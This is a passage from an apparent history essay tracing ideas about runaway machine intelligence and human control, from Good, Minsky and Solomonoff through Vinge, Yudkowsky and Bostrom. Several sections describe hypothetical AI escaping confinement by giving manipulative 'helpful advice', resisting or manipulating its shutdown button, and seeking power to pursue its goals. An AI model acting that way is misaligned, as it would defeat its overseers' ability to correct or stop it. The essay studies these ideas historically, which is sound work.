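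Fredkin told McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Some colleagues agreed with him but thought it would be "a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that the machines were coming, which he thought would be too late. This is only his side of private conversations, but it fits the 1972 poll, which found more concern about takeover than researchers had expressed in print.

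McCorduck also quotes Minsky as wanting "a certain number of people worrying about" whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. He thought that someone who started preparing then might be the only person able to help decades later. These remarks are better evidence than the *Life* article that he took the problem of control seriously.

### How fast a runaway would go

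Moravec was at Stanford when he wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which he revised in 1978. He thought AI was struggling mainly because its computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow. He worked this out from human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation on an image, such as finding edges.
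3. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the visual system performs about 10,000 such operations every second.
4. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds for one operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He cut the figure to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

Moravec believed engineers could close the gap in ten years. He said researchers had avoided the problem, partly through wishful thinking and partly because they feared that talking about it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. This is direct testimony that fear of losing funding kept researchers quiet, but about slow computers rather than danger.

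He also had an answer to Lighthill's point about the combinatorial explosion, although he didn't present it as one. He agreed that the work of finding the best possible design multiplies with the number of parts, but argued that a designer can build small subassemblies and then combine them. If a device has twelve parts, with ten options for each, trying every combination takes a trillion trials. Designing four subassemblies of three parts takes 1,000 trials each, and finding the best way to combine them might take another 10,000, for a total of 14,000. This produces a working design, though probably a bulkier and less efficient one than the best possible. The method fails when the right choice for one part depends on all the others.

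Moravec expected better computers to help researchers write better programs, and he expected these gains to "improve the very systems being used, causing more speedup". This is a milder version of Good's third claim, in which people still take part in each round. Moravec thought the outcome would complete a revolution in the nature of life, as fast technological evolution replaced the slow evolution of DNA. He returned to the subject in *Intelligent Machines: How to Get There From Here and What to do Afterwards* (1977).

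In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", a passage *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He wanted to build them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would strike sooner or later, and that a bigger and more diverse culture could deal with such dangers better. Good had also linked survival to the machine, but he meant the survival of man, whereas Moravec wrote of "our culture". If the machines replaced people, Moravec's argument would work only for someone who counts the machines' culture as ours.

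Neither Good nor Moravec gave a formula for the runaway. Solomonoff did, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which appeared in a management journal. He was an old hand in the field, and Grace Solomonoff's biography, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), places him at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. He imagined a time when machines could work as computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, counting people and machines, with the starting size as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. With *R* = 1, a year's spending at starting prices would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has. He then wrote two equations:

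- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows by as many artificial researchers as the money buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of the starting size would halve the cost every four years.

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the square, a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Periods of 4, 2, 1 and ½ years, and so on, never add up to more than 8 years. The community therefore reaches infinite size at a definite date. Solomonoff expected that in about forty years ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would cost 100 million dollars. If somebody then spent ten million dollars a year, *R* would be 0.1 and the community would reach infinite size after about 11 years. Ten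 times the spending shortens this to less than five years, and a tenth lengthens it to about 21.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even this depends on his assumption that progress never gets harder. If each doubling of computing power per dollar instead took twice as much research as the last, then with the same starting rates and spending, the community would be a little under four times its original size after 11 years. After that it would double about every five years, without ever becoming infinite. Solomonoff's equations improve on Good's "unquestionably" because they show which assumption the runaway depends on, but his only evidence for that assumption was the past record of computer prices.

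His near-term estimates were as wide as McCarthy's. He thought a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the main bottleneck, might be between 1 and 50 years away, most likely 2 to 25. The transcriber of the online copy adds up his intervals and puts the final stage, machines far more capable than the whole community, between 2022 and 2076. He also noted that Newell and Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Eurisko, a newer program by Douglas Lenat, had done well on several problems but could not devise good rules for improving itself.

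Solomonoff went no further than McCarthy on control. He feared that people would face a century's worth of inventions in one year, and he wanted the machines to explain each new technology and predict the effects of using it. He wrote that people would be foolish to use a technology the machines could not make understandable. He warned that people might bias a prediction by giving the machine selected data, but he did not consider that the machine itself might bias it.

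### Badly stated wishes

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote a story between June 1979 and January 1980 about a program that does exactly what its designers meant it to. In *True Names*, a team at America's National Security Agency writes a program to protect large computer systems. They design it to live inside a system and slowly gain power, whatever mistakes the operators make. Managers cancel the project, but somebody carelessly leaves a copy running. Years later, under the name the Mailman, the program is taking over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners.

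In the afterword, Minsky (1984) expected that programmers would soon stop spelling out procedures and would tell a computer what they wanted, leaving "intention-understanding programs" to write the code. He saw three risks in this.

People may not know what they want. Minsky thought the mind had no single self with unmixed wishes for a computer to discover, though everyone is tempted to think their wishes are clear and only hard to put into words. He wrote that if a genie offered three wishes, the sensible first wish would be to ask what one wants most.

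People who let a servant choose its methods also risk accidents, and the danger grows with the number of methods the servant may use. They might not learn that it has misunderstood them until it is too late to turn back. Wiener had made this point with his bottle factory, and Minsky made it with the tales of Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs to make themselves increasingly powerful, which they would be tempted to do to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. Then "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours, perhaps with the kind intention of protecting us from ourselves. In 1966 he had spent half a sentence on control and left the question open, but now he gave a reason why people might lose it.

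If Minsky was right about wishes, a machine could obey perfectly and still do harm, because the person giving the orders had not understood them. Good, Samuel and McCarthy had all treated an obedient machine as a safe one. McCarthy had proposed a partial remedy in September 1976, in comments on a paper Minsky had written for a study of the future. He wanted machines to obey and also to give the user a full picture of the consequences of every course of action, which he thought was attainable. This would help with the first two risks, since a person who sees the consequences can withdraw the wish, but not with the third, because a machine that had put its own goals first would have no reason to give an honest picture.

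### Vinge and the singularity

Vinge said in a 2001 interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 the magazine *Omni* published his piece of about 900 words, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

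Vinge held that nobody could say anything reliable about the world after an ultraintelligent machine, because the ideas would no longer come from people. Good had not made this claim. He thought the machine would transform society unimaginably, but he went on to discuss its price and its likely parts. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, in a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant only that ordinary progress would become very fast.

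In March 1993 Vinge gave a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium and expanded the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had complained that enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the past thirty years, and he based them on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He cited a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's later estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some participants thought that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak to match the brain.

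Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and progress would level off early in the 2000s. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion raises the same doubt about Good's third claim, and Vinge stated it in a form that people could check.

Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, his description of the intelligence explosion, his proviso that the machine be docile, and his forecast that one would probably be built in the twentieth century. He left out Good's opening sentence, about the survival of man. Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of people than people are the tools of rabbits. Simon and Samuel had both assumed that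 computers would remain tools, and Good's proviso had at least allowed for that possibility.

Vinge then argued that people could not confine such a machine. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed surrounding it with physical barriers or rules so that people could examine its results and use them safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the masters would last almost two years for the prisoner. He argued that over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, so competitors would build machines without such rules. He also thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody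 else got them first.

Vinge's argument about advice is strong because people would build the machine to get advice. They could make the prison safer by asking fewer questions, but each restriction would make the machine less useful. The argument is weaker on what the prisoner could know, because extra time to think does not tell him what his masters are like if they send him very little information. Vinge himself pointed out that a dog's mind running very fast might never reach a human insight. Confinement would therefore work better against a machine that is only fast than against one that is also much better at understanding people.

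### A new audience

Vinge's readers were mainly people outside AI research. *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of his 1993 talk. Kevin Kelly profiled him in *Singular Visionary*, which Elon University lists as a January 1995 *Wired* article. Kelly wrote that many veterans of the internet said *True Names* had influenced their ideas about how to run it. Science fiction writers also took up the word "singularity". A 1989 story in *Analog* credited the singularity to "Vernor and Vinge", as if he were two people, and by 1994 a critic had described enthusiasm for it as an illness.

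The most productive audience was the extropian mailing list, which began in 1991 and whose members hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes hundreds of discussions there about ideas that members and others later published, but subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians cannot easily tell who thought of what. Fifteen posts by eight people survive from a September 1998 debate about the singularity, under the names of Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues (1998). Finney discussed whether people could ever understand the beings that came after them. Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, each contributed two posts.

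In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone trace its history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). The institute somewhat resembled the association Good had proposed thirty years earlier to discuss the ultraintelligent machine, but at first it also meant to build one. Yudkowsky's "default scenario" was a program that rapidly improved itself and so gained "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this potential unavoidable, and concluded that everything depended on the machine's goals. The institute eventually stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

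### Making a programme out of docility

Good had written that human control depended on the machine being "docile", and Yudkowsky tried to define what that one word should mean. He called a machine Friendly if its actions were on the whole benevolent and good for humanity. He proposed that its main goal should be to become more friendly, learning from experience what that involved.

Yudkowsky next proposed that the machine should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever their wishes would then agree. This addresses the problem of Minsky's genie by asking the machine to work out what people want most. Good had made a similar suggestion in 1982, that one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. Yudkowsky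 instead made working out people's wishes the machine's purpose from the start. Somebody still has to give the machine that purpose correctly the first time, and he left unclear how much agreement among people would be enough.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom had been writing about the subject since 1997, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which is slightly weaker than Good's definition because of the word "practically". Burden and colleagues describe his best-known example, a machine with the harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It calculates that it can make more by turning the earth into a factory and stopping people from interfering. Limiting it to a million paperclips does not help much, because it can never be quite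 certain that it has counted correctly and could use the whole planet to keep counting.

The example rests on two ideas. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a cleverer machine need not have wiser aims. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would still share some aims, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and resisting changes to their goals, because these help achieve almost any goal. McCarthy had told Michie in 1972 that machines were unlikely to want power as people do. Even if he was right, Omohundro's argument implies that machines will seek power as a means to their other goals.

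Nate Soares and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to the off switch. They considered a machine with a shutdown button and asked how much it should value being shut down. If doing its job is worth 10 to the machine and being shut down is worth 3, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If being shut down is worth 12, it will try to make them press it. The obvious compromise is to make both worth 10, but then the machine might prefer a gamble with an even chance of being worth 20 or nothing, provided it can get people to press the button whenever the gamble fails. It would end up with 20 or 10, an average of 15. Good had worried in 1970 that a machine would outwit its operators, and this work shows that the problem starts earlier, with the machine's preferences.

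All this assumes a machine that calculates which action has the highest expected value and takes it. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not obviously behave this way, so high intelligence does not seem to require it. The examples are therefore warnings about one kind of machine. They also depend less on the intelligence explosion than they seem to, because a paperclip machine needs to be very capable, but it doesn't matter whether it became so in a week or over fifty years.

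Established scientists were slow to accept these ideas. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in 2045, at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Twenty years later Rees co-edited the book in which Burden and colleagues described the subject as an academic discipline. Burden and colleagues think the publicity around Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. By the 2010s people could make a living from the questions Michie had wanted to discuss in the 1970s, when he failed to arrange a second meeting.

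### Who cited Good

People continued to use Good's argument between Michie's reading list and Vinge's talk, but they did not often mention him. Julius Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974) is a partial exception. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes its remark that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine may take over and make people redundant. The first part of the remark is Good's opening sentence with "depends" changed to "may depend".

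| Decade | Text | What it takes from Good |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Michie's reading list, 1972 | The 1965 chapter, among several papers |
| 1970s | Lukasiewicz, 1974 | His term and his opening sentence, slightly changed |
| 1980s | Minsky | No mention; his examples come from fiction |
| 1980s | Solomonoff | No mention |
| 1990s | Vinge | The definition, the explosion and the proviso, at length |
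| 2010s | Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Four texts, from 1959 to 1982 |
| 2020s | Burden and colleagues | The explosion paragraph, from what they call a "seminal paper" |

The table is a small sample, not a count of citations, but it suggests that Vinge did more than anyone else to make Good the recognised source of the argument. Minsky and Solomonoff, who were much closer to Good's own circle, made the argument without citing him. Vinge thought this was normal. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently".

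### Bostrom's verdict on the pioneers

Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that the pioneers of AI mostly did not consider machines more intelligent than people is wrong about at least two of the four leading figures. Minsky and McCarthy both wrote about such machines.

Simon fits the verdict best, since he wrote about machines matching people. He and Newell tried to make the General Problem Solver improve itself, but a program can get better at its puzzles without coming near human ability. Michie is harder to place, because the complicated networks he warned about in print could take over without being more intelligent than people. By 1963, Shannon and some of RAND's experts had also raised the idea of machines overtaking people.

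Bostrom's statement is more accurate about what the pioneers published. Someone who read only the journals and textbooks of the period could easily conclude that nobody had thought of the possibility.

### The argument in 2026

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others used Good's argument in a joint paper. Hinton and Bengio did much of the work behind modern neural networks, the kind of machine Good had expected to become ultraintelligent. Pachocki works at OpenAI and Clark at Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable systems. In 1979 Fredkin had said he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry.

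Their standing does not make Good's third claim true. The claim still depends on whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it, and Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that it would not. Researchers at these companies can now look for the answer in their own work, which nobody could do when the best programs played chess at the level of county amateurs. Vinge's forecast extends to about 2030.
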